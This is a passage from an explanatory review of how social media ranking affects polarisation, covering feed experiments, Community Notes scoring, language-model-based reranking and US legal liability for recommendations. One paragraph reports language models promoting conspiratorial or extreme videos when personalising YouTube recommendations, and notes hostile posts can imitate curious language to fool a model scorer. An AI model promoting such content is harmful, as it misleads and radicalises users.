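The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the study began. People on the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a wish to control what they read. Because the ranked feed was the default, many chronological users had probably tried it before. The experiment therefore shows what happens when such people turn ranking on, which may differ from what happens when people use a ranked feed for the first time.

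### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, so its effects may cancel each other out. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a study that changed the ranking of only one kind of content.

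The participants were 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political. A browser extension intercepted each person's ranked feed and sent it to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features. These included hostility to the other party, support for political violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four features counted as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6 per cent of the average feed.

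The study ran in July and August 2024, and each participant took part for ten days. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. Over the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and left a control group's feed alone. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds that suited the participant's politics. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

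| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth, in surveys within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in surveys within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The effects were similar for both parties. Three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few could have guessed what answers the researchers expected. Because the groups differed only in the position or number of hostile posts, the results are strong evidence that such posts can make people feel colder towards the other party, at least briefly.

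The estimates are imprecise: the intervals for warmth after the study run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees in one direction and from 0.17 to 4.79 in the other, so both only just exclude zero. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts changed feelings about as much as adding a quarter more. Posts that attack the other side may have the most influence when they match the reader's own politics, as the added ones did, or the true effects may differ and the samples were too small to show it.

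Piccardi and colleagues equate the 2.11-degree change in their results with about three years of growth in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but a difference measured after one week may fade, while the national trend has lasted for decades. The changes in anger and sadness were already gone in the survey at the end of the study.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect feelings, but it did not test X's ranking as a whole. The audit by Milli and colleagues shows that Twitter's ranking selected more hostile posts than a chronological timeline did. Together, these findings make it plausible that engagement-based ranking increases affective polarisation, but they come from different years and versions of the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole ranked feed and found no such increase.

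### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | No detected change in attitudes |
| X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No detected change in attitudes |
| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | More conservative views on some issues, same feelings towards parties |
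| X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | 7 days | Warmer or colder feelings towards the other party |

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when similar experiments are compared. Both tests of switching ranking off found no effect on political attitudes, and both tests of an entire ranked feed found no effect on affective polarisation. Meta's experiment, with more than 20,000 people, was large enough to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the shift on X, so sample size can't explain why it found none.

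The direction of the switch is a promising explanation, but nobody has tested it on Facebook or Instagram, where the researchers had no comparable group of people who already used a chronological feed. Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some indirect support, since leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, reduced people's reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the habit of checking the app, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking.

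The results also depend on which opinions a study measures. Feelings about parties form over many years, while someone may have only a weak opinion about a new criminal investigation or a foreign leader. Gauthier and colleagues asked about specific events in the news and found that those opinions shifted, but found no shift in party loyalty. Meta's researchers concentrated on broader measures, so they might have missed a similar shift in opinions about particular stories.

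The effects of platform and year are harder to separate. X in 2023 had a new owner, looser moderation and a ranking that favoured conservative posts, while Facebook in 2020 was suppressing inflammatory material. X users also see far more political posts than Facebook users do. About a third of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw were political, partly because the researchers had screened out people whose feeds contained little politics. Their study also ran during a tense period that included an attempt on Trump's life and Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race.

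The commentary *Platform-independent experiments on social media* suggests another reason why Piccardi's results differ from Meta's. Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed according to the content of individual posts, while Meta's experiments changed broad features such as the order or sources of posts. This explanation fits the pattern well, since Facebook's chronological feed almost halved uncivil content, which might have made people feel warmer towards their opponents if nothing else had changed. To test the explanation directly, researchers would need to make both kinds of change on the same platform at the same time.

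### What these experiments cannot detect

These experiments compare two groups of people, so they don't measure the supply effects that Clementson describes, which reach both groups. Suppose ranking has led politicians to write angrier posts, newspapers and television repeat them, and everyone in the country becomes 5 degrees colder towards the other party as a result. If a chronological feed then makes half the participants 1 degree warmer, the experiment measures that 1-degree effect but not the 5-degree effect on everyone.

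*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials can miss some of social media's effects. Such trials work best when one person's outcome doesn't depend on what happens to others, but people on social media constantly influence one another, and polarisation is partly a property of the whole network. Trials can miss benefits as well as harms. If many people became calmer at once, they might write calmer posts and so calm others, but a trial that changed only a few feeds would miss this effect.

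These trials also can't measure the effects of ten or fifteen years of use. Nearly all the participants were adults with established accounts, habits and opinions, so the results may not apply to a teenager whose first contact with politics comes through a ranked feed. Averages can hide large changes in a few people. If ranking drove one person in a thousand towards political violence, a study of 5,000 people would include about five such people, and their answers would barely change the average.

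Comparisons over longer periods can capture some of these effects, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation in the United States grew most between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media, so people's own use of social media probably didn't drive most of the increase in those years. But the period ended before ranked feeds had spread to most large platforms, and the comparison can't rule out indirect effects on people offline.

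A more informative experiment would change the feeds of whole communities. If a company gave every user in some randomly chosen towns a different ranking, the results would include the effects that neighbours have on one another, and local politicians and newspapers might adapt to what spreads under the new ranking. The experiment would still miss any change in national politics, because people in every town would hear the same presidential candidates.

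## Ranking by something other than engagement

A company that stops ranking posts by predicted engagement needs another score to rank them by. That score could be based on what users say in surveys, how reliable the source is, or whether people who usually disagree with each other approve of the post. The company could also let users or outside developers choose the score. Like engagement, these measures are proxies, and each has its own errors and weaknesses that authors can exploit.

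### Survey answers

A platform can ask a sample of users to rate posts, then train a model to predict the missing ratings. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, described such a system in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and it counts time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for the viewers who don't answer. If a viewer would watch either of two videos for ten minutes, but the chance of a high rating is 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second, the expected valued watchtime is 8 minutes for the first and 3 for the second.

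Platforms can also survey users about how posts affect other people. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in the *New York Times* article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. It then trained a model to demote posts that users would probably call bad. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a milder version that left more of those posts in the feed and did not reduce visits.

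Survey answers are harder to fake than likes, because the company decides whom to ask. Authors can still imitate the titles and formats that the model associates with high ratings. Surveys also don't reveal falsehoods that respondents believe.

### The reliability of the source

A feed can instead give each publisher a reliability score and move its posts up or down accordingly. Facebook had such scores, and Roose and colleagues reported that it gave them more weight after the 2020 election, which made large news outlets more prominent. The scores can come from experts or from the public. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by Twitter staff, cites research in which people on both political sides largely agreed about which news sources were good, even when they knew their ratings might affect a feed.

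Rating outlets takes much less work than checking every story, but it penalises an unreliable site's accurate articles and lets a respected newspaper's mistakes through. New and local outlets may have no record to judge, and most posts don't link to a publisher. A site with a low score can move to a new web address, or its supporters can post its claims as screenshots.

### Approval from both sides

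Bridging-based ranking promotes content that is approved by people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. The ratings determine which notes the public sees, not where the post ranks in the feed.

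An early version of Birdwatch selected notes that at least 84 per cent of raters found helpful, so one political side could get a note published by voting in large numbers. Wojcik and colleagues replaced this rule with matrix factorisation, the kind of method that recommender systems use to match users with films. It predicts how rater u will rate note n:

r̂(u,n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The terms are:

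- μ is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. Their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else.

The software calculates positions on the axis from who has agreed with whom; nobody labels the two ends as left and right. X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40 and marks it as unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Any other note remains labelled "needs more ratings".

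In the following invented example, μ is 0.3, no rater is unusually lenient, and every rater's position is either +1 or −1.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the +1 side | Helpful ratings from the −1 side | Share helpful | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 of 10 | No ratings | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings. Viewpoint explains the disagreement, so little is left for i_n to explain. For note C, any values of f_n and i_n that add up to 0.7 would fit. The software penalises large values, and the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the software attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. The 84 per cent rule would have published A and C but not B, while bridging publishes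 only B.

Bridging also gives each side a near-veto. If all five raters on the −1 side had called note B unhelpful, its i_n would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, however accurate the note was. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation* cites research in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters could suppress particular notes. X has added defences, including software that looks for groups of people who rate together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026). The original system also scored every note provisionally, then calculated the final verdicts without the raters who had disagreed too often with the provisional ones. This removes careless raters, but it can also remove people who were right when most others were wrong.

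Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, objects that facts don't need a consensus vote to be accurate. He has a stake in the question because he argues for professional fact-checking, but his objection follows directly from the bridging formula, which measures agreement. Agreement is useful evidence of accuracy only when both sides are willing to accept corrections that hurt their own side.

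### What Community Notes has achieved

Published notes seem to inform people. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note selected by matrix factorisation were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22 per cent for notes selected by the 84 per cent rule. In a later survey, notes selected by matrix factorisation reduced agreement by about 26 per cent. Twitter also randomly showed or hid notes during normal use, and users who saw them were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the tweet.

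A Community Note reduces a post's total spread much less than its spread after the note appears, because most notes arrive late. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a note cuts reposts by 46.1 per cent after it appears, but cuts reposts over the post's lifetime by only 11.6 per cent and lifetime views by 5.5 per cent. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that notes take 15 hours on average to be published, by which time a post has typically reached 80 per cent of its audience.

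Most proposed notes never appear. In the data that Slaughter and colleagues used, only 16.9 per cent of posts with a proposed note got one that raters found helpful. If those posts were otherwise typical, notes reduced reposts across all the posts by about 2 per cent (0.169 × 11.6 per cent). This helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* reports no evidence that introducing the system reduced overall engagement with misleading tweets. The two studies are compatible because Slaughter and colleagues measured the effect of notes on the posts that received them, while the other study measured the programme's effect on the whole platform.

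Coverage is poorest on divisive subjects, where the two sides rarely approve the same note. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined 189 posts on X that made false claims about the American midterm elections. Only 13 had a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). NewsGuard chose the posts from claims it had already debunked, so the figure may not apply to all election falsehoods. Coverage of health posts is also slow and patchy. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that the first note on a misleading health post took a median of 10.4 hours to appear. Raters took another 7.2 hours when they reached a verdict, but they never reached one for 87.9 per cent of the notes.

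AI systems can now write notes too, but people still rate the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that these systems helped increase the number of notes shown on X by 86 per cent. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters judged 13.07 per cent of one system's notes helpful, against 18.02 per cent of human ones, but also judged a smaller share of them unhelpful (1.12 against 4.13 per cent). Writing notes faster does not speed up the ratings. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* found that a note could be accurate and neutral and still not be published.

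Published notes also had side effects in a study cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, where they increased anger in the replies by 13.2 per cent and moral outrage by 16 per cent. Notes don't seem to change what corrected users post later, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

Meta replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with its own version of Community Notes in 2025 and began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The change removed a ranking signal as well as a label. The Decoder reports that Meta could demote posts that fact-checkers rated false, whereas a note does not affect a post's distribution. Meta published about 900 notes in the first six months,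 while fact-checks led to labels on about 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union over a similar period. The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort, because Meta's software can apply one fact-check to many copies of the same claim.

### Letting users choose

A platform can avoid choosing a single score by giving people controls. Most already offer buttons such as "not interested", but these may do little. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used data from more than 20,000 volunteers to test YouTube's controls. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "not interested" prevented only 11 per cent. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a more ambitious tool, by Kolluri and colleagues, that lets people rerank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

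Outside developers can also supply the ranking, which supporters call middleware. Bluesky already lets anyone publish a feed for others to use. People could choose a feed from a newspaper, a church or a hobbyist without losing touch with friends on the platform, and a developer who filled a feed with provocative posts could lose users to another feed.

Outside developers can rank feeds on Bluesky partly because posts there are public. To rank a Facebook feed, an outside company would need to read posts that users' friends had shared privately, the kind of access that let Kogan collect data for Cambridge Analytica. A developer could also take money to promote certain posts. Few people change their settings, so the default feed would still determine what most users see.

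### Language models and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Language models can score posts for qualities that only human readers could once judge, such as whether an argument would interest both parties. The largest published test of such scores is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which invited researchers to propose new rankings and had expert judges choose among them. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report results for five rankings, three from the competition and two they chose themselves.

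The researchers recruited 9,386 Americans, who installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to the platforms' usual feeds. Effects on affective polarisation are in standard deviations.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
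| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | Not significant |
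| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues got by demoting hostile posts, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

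The effect is small and only moderately certain. The researchers had listed ten outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among the ten at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about 40 per cent. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, which supports the result. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, which Add News was meant to increase.

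Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking apparently did not maximise time on the site. But the extension worked only on computers, and some of the changes could reflect people switching to or from their phones.

Users also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 standard deviations), mainly in the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes groups. Add News reduced polarisation the most, but the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic algorithm reduced it almost as much without a significant decline in experience. That makes it the most promising of the five, although its effect was not distinguishable from that of Uprank Bridging alone.

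If a platform adopted such scores, people would have a reason to write posts that score well. A hostile post can imitate the language of curiosity ("I'm just wondering why these people hate our country"), and a language model might score it as genuine curiosity. The choice of model also matters. When Ghasemian and colleagues gave three models the same instructions to personalise YouTube's recommendations, only one did not promote conspiratorial or extreme videos, and it also declined most explicitly partisan requests. A company could therefore change the politics of its feed by switching models, without changing its instructions.

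### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

A change meant to improve welfare can also alter what a recommender learns about its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week in spring 2022, the platform tried to reduce late-night use by showing users short videos of celebrities telling them to go to sleep.

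The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the campaign. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software raised the scores of the reminder videos until one appeared in the feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with a control group of 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the control group.

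Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the campaign group, and total use rose by 2.18 per cent. The bonus ended with the campaign, but late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later.

The researchers think this happened because the platform had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it had little chance to correct the estimate. The reminders prompted reactions that revealed the interest, and the system then recommended more videos of related kinds. Adding civil posts or reliable news to a feed might likewise give the system information about users that it then exploits for engagement.

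The experiment is strong evidence that the campaign backfired, because assignment was random and the sample was large. The evidence for the explanation is less direct. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent and celebrity entertainment's share by only 0.6 per cent, which is odd if the system had mainly detected an interest in celebrities. People who stay up later may watch different things, which would also change their recommendations. The researchers measured use, not sleep or satisfaction, so they can't say how much harm the extra viewing did.

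### Does a better feed cost engagement?

Some theoretical models build in a conflict between satisfying users and protecting society. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that also considers the opinions of people in a user's social network. The more of that network it takes into account, the less opinions split into clusters and the less satisfied users are. But the model defines satisfaction as closeness between a post and the user's existing opinion, so any different view lowers it by definition.

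On real platforms, how much use a company loses by ranking on something other than engagement depends on how long it waits before measuring. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Tom Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ranking at large platforms, conclude that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding survey answers and measures of quality can keep more of them. Some of this evidence comes from company tests that outsiders can't check.

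Facebook tested sending some people only their most relevant notifications. Meta's analytics team reports in *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022) that these people used the app less at first, but that the loss faded over the following year and became an increase. A test lasting only a few weeks would have led the company to reject the change. The test covered only notifications, though, and usage might not recover in the same way with a feed that ranks by something other than engagement.

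Competition can make a company unwilling to be the first to adopt a calmer feed. Suppose two rival apps each hold their users for 50 minutes a day. If one adopts a calmer feed, it loses five of those minutes to the other. If both do, each loses only one minute, because users have no livelier rival to switch to. The experiments offer some support for this worry, since people who got a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

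High retention doesn't prove that users are glad the product exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on deactivating their accounts for four weeks. If everyone else stayed, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

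Someone measuring a product's value in the usual way would record only the first pair of figures and conclude that users benefit. The second pair suggests that many people stay because leaving on their own would cut them off from their friends. This weakens the proposal by Kleinberg and colleagues to treat return visits as a sign of what people want on reflection, because a person can think carefully, wish the app did not exist and still open it. The study covers students and whole platforms, so it doesn't show how much of the problem a different ranking would solve.

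### Whose values?

Every replacement for engagement favours some people's values. Source scores favour outlets that meet the raters' standards of journalism. Bridging favours claims that both sides already accept, which can disadvantage a minority whose demands offend the majority. Scores that penalise moral outrage treat anger about a massacre much like anger about a football referee's decision. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but somebody still has to decide which conflicts count as constructive.

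Ranking by engagement also depends on someone's judgement. Employees at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like, which favours people who enjoy arguing. The objection that other rankings impose someone's values is therefore more a reason to publish the scoring rule and let others contest it than to keep the present one. Letting each user choose a feed would partly answer the objection, but it would not help people harmed by what others choose to read.

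## Who is legally answerable for a recommendation

Suppose a stranger posts a video of a dangerous stunt, a platform's software selects a child to recommend it to, and the child dies copying it. Whether the parents can sue the platform depends on how a court classifies the recommendation. The court could treat it as part of publishing someone else's speech, as the platform's own speech, or as part of a product's design. In the United States, each classification has roughly the following consequences.

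| A recommendation is | A lawsuit over harm | A law restricting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's speech | Usually fails, because a federal statute gives platforms immunity | The platform has a weaker claim that the law restricts its own expression |
| The platform's own speech | Escapes the immunity, but may fail because the Constitution protects speech | Must satisfy the constitutional protection of speech |
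| Product design | Can proceed if the claimant shows that the design caused the harm | Is easier to defend, much like a safety rule |

A company that faces both lawsuits and new laws therefore has reason to give different answers in different courtrooms.

### Someone else's speech

The immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Under its central sentence, no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" party. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the service. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling that treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. That ruling gave other services a reason not to moderate at all.

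The statute does not mention recommendations, so courts had to decide whether it covers them. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families argued that Facebook's algorithms had shown Hamas's material to likely sympathisers. The federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim two to one. The majority reasoned that publishers have always decided where to place material and whom to show it to, and that using software for this doesn't turn another person's post into Facebook's. Robert Katzmann, the dissenting judge, thought that when Facebook suggests a friend or a group, it sends its own message that the user would like them.

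In 2023 the Supreme Court left open whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a companion case about an attack in Istanbul, the Court held unanimously that the platforms had not aided and abetted the killers. The platforms' algorithms matched all kinds of content with users likely to view it and gave Islamic State no special treatment, and the connection to the attack was too remote. The justices thought the *Gonzalez* claim would fail for much the same reasons, so they did not interpret Section 230.

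A ranking rule that ignores content can still favour extreme posts, as the model by Germano and colleagues shows. But liability for aiding and abetting depends on what a company knowingly did to help, so *Taamneh* does not rule out other kinds of claim over the same algorithms.

Other federal appeals courts have largely followed *Force*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer, but the court held that Section 230 blocked her claim. The immunity also covers decisions to remove content or accounts. On 30 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Meta was acting as a publisher when it cancelled a Canadian news site's account, and so rejected the site's complaint (Konnath, 2026, *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal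 Over Account Ban*).

### The platform's own speech

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech, including the choice of which other people's speech to present. For example, a state can't tell a newspaper which letters to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed using its own standards for removing or demoting posts.

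A footnote set aside feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked separately whether the First Amendment protects an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts that user will like, which is close to how engagement-based ranking works.

Less than two months later, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* in ruling against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after TikTok recommended a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, it isn't information provided by somebody else, so Section 230 doesn't cover it. The court let her mother's claim over the recommendation go ahead, but did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for the death.

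The ruling exposes a tension in the companies' position. They tell legislatures that their feeds are their own expression, but tell injured people that the feeds contain only what others have expressed. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit’s Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) calls the court's reasoning "pure poppycock". One can reasonably argue that the two positions are compatible, because the First Amendment protects selecting material, while Section 230 depends on who supplied it. Similarly, the editor of an anthology expresses a view by choosing poems that other people wrote.

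That answer is weaker when the complaint is about the selection, because the person who filmed the blackout video did not choose to show it to a ten-year-old. *Anderson* doesn't make platforms automatically liable for what they recommend. A company that loses its immunity can still argue that the First Amendment protects its speech.

California's law SB 976 has tested the question that *Moody* left open. It requires a parent's consent before a service shows a child a personalised feed, and sets a default limit of one hour a day. Meta, YouTube and TikTok asked a federal court to block the law while their case continued. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused, in a ruling that Masnick (2026) quotes and attacks in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*. The companies argued that their feeds convey messages, such as YouTube's view that a user will find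 a video interesting and enriching. Davila found that they had not yet shown this, and described a feed that relies on predictions from past behaviour as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

Masnick replies that deciding what people want to read is a judgement, and that publishers and shops make it all the time. A mirror is also a poor comparison for a feed whose weights employees choose. But a company can make a choice without expressing anything. Airlines set fares with predictive models, for example, and few people would call a fare a message. The dispute is over whether choosing weights to keep people on an app is more like editing or pricing.

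Davila's reasoning could even help the companies elsewhere. The court in *Anderson* denied immunity because it considered the feed the platform's own speech, and that is harder to argue if a feed only mirrors its users.

### Product design

Claimants can try to avoid both arguments by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The claim did not depend on anything that other users had posted.

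Lawyers have since applied this theory to whole feeds. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) describes two verdicts reached in the same week of March 2026. A California jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded $6 million. The judge had let the case reach trial because it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues". A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety on its platforms, and in August a judge added $567 million for teenagers' mental health. Neither jury had to consider whether ranking spreads falsehood or political hostility.

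Techdirt objects that design can't be separated from content, because endless scrolling and autoplay wouldn't keep anyone on Instagram if every post were a video of paint drying. The law professor Eric Goldman similarly calls the line between design and publishing "illusory", because the service consists of other people's posts and the design is a way of presenting them.

The paint example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but design may be necessary too. Suppose the same videos hold a teenager for 30 minutes in a feed that ends and for 90 minutes in one that doesn't. The endless feed causes the extra hour of viewing, whatever the videos contain. This argument is harder to apply to recommendation than to endless scrolling, because all a recommender does is choose between posts. Showing that it caused harm usually means pointing to the posts it chose.

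In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Meta could not appeal a decision denying it immunity until later in the case. The ruling left the immunity question undecided and let about 2,400 addiction lawsuits continue, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. Sophia Cope of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that small services can't afford to fight long cases that Section 230 should have ended at the start. They may remove lawful posts to avoid the risk.

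Later that month Meta settled with nearly every state, though not with New Mexico or Florida. The deal ended a trial over teenage addiction and committed the company to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. KRWG's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) puts the total at $18 billion. Reuters, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion*, gives $17.1 billion, including $459.2 million for six states' claims over Cambridge Analytica. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the features were defective or whether Section 230 protected them.

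In 2022 a white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' relatives sued several companies, arguing that addictive feeds had helped to radicalise him. A lower appeals court dismissed the claims under Section 230 in 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, but for a different reason.

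In the claims against Meta, Snap, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the majority held that the claimants had not adequately alleged that the shooting was a foreseeable result of the platforms' design. The killer's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *Social media companies not liable for 2022 Buffalo far-right mass shooting*. The claims against Amazon, Twitch, Discord and 4chan failed because they did not identify addictive features clearly enough.

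The majority left open whether Section 230 protected Meta and the others in that group (WXXI News, *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims*, 2026). Judge Caitlin Halligan suggested that users directly harmed by an addictive design might have a claim, unlike people those users go on to hurt. The families' lawyer, John Elmore, pointed out that this view would let the gunman sue but not his victims. The distinction follows from ordinary rules about foreseeable harm, but it excludes people harmed as a result of a feed they may never have used.

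The three dissenting judges would have let some of the claims continue. The families could then have sought internal records of what the platforms recommended to the gunman, evidence that outside researchers almost never see.

### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

On 21 October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay New Mexico just over $25 billion for misleading statements, not for how it ranked content. The state had sued under a consumer protection law in 2021, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its executives were misleading. Some concerned users' control over their data, and others concerned how Facebook dealt with hate speech and misinformation. One was Zuckerberg's claim that "we do not profit from misinformation or hate". Because the penalty was for Meta's own statements, the court did not have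 to decide whose speech a recommendation is.

The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the jury counted violations. It multiplied the statements by the number of people in New Mexico who might have seen them, to get 43,899,725 violations, or about 1.7 million per statement. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty was about $219 billion. Mathew chose $575 per violation, according to KultureGeek's *Les 25 milliards contre Meta testent les limites du calcul par violation*. If the jury had counted each of the 26 statements once, the maximum would have been $130,000.

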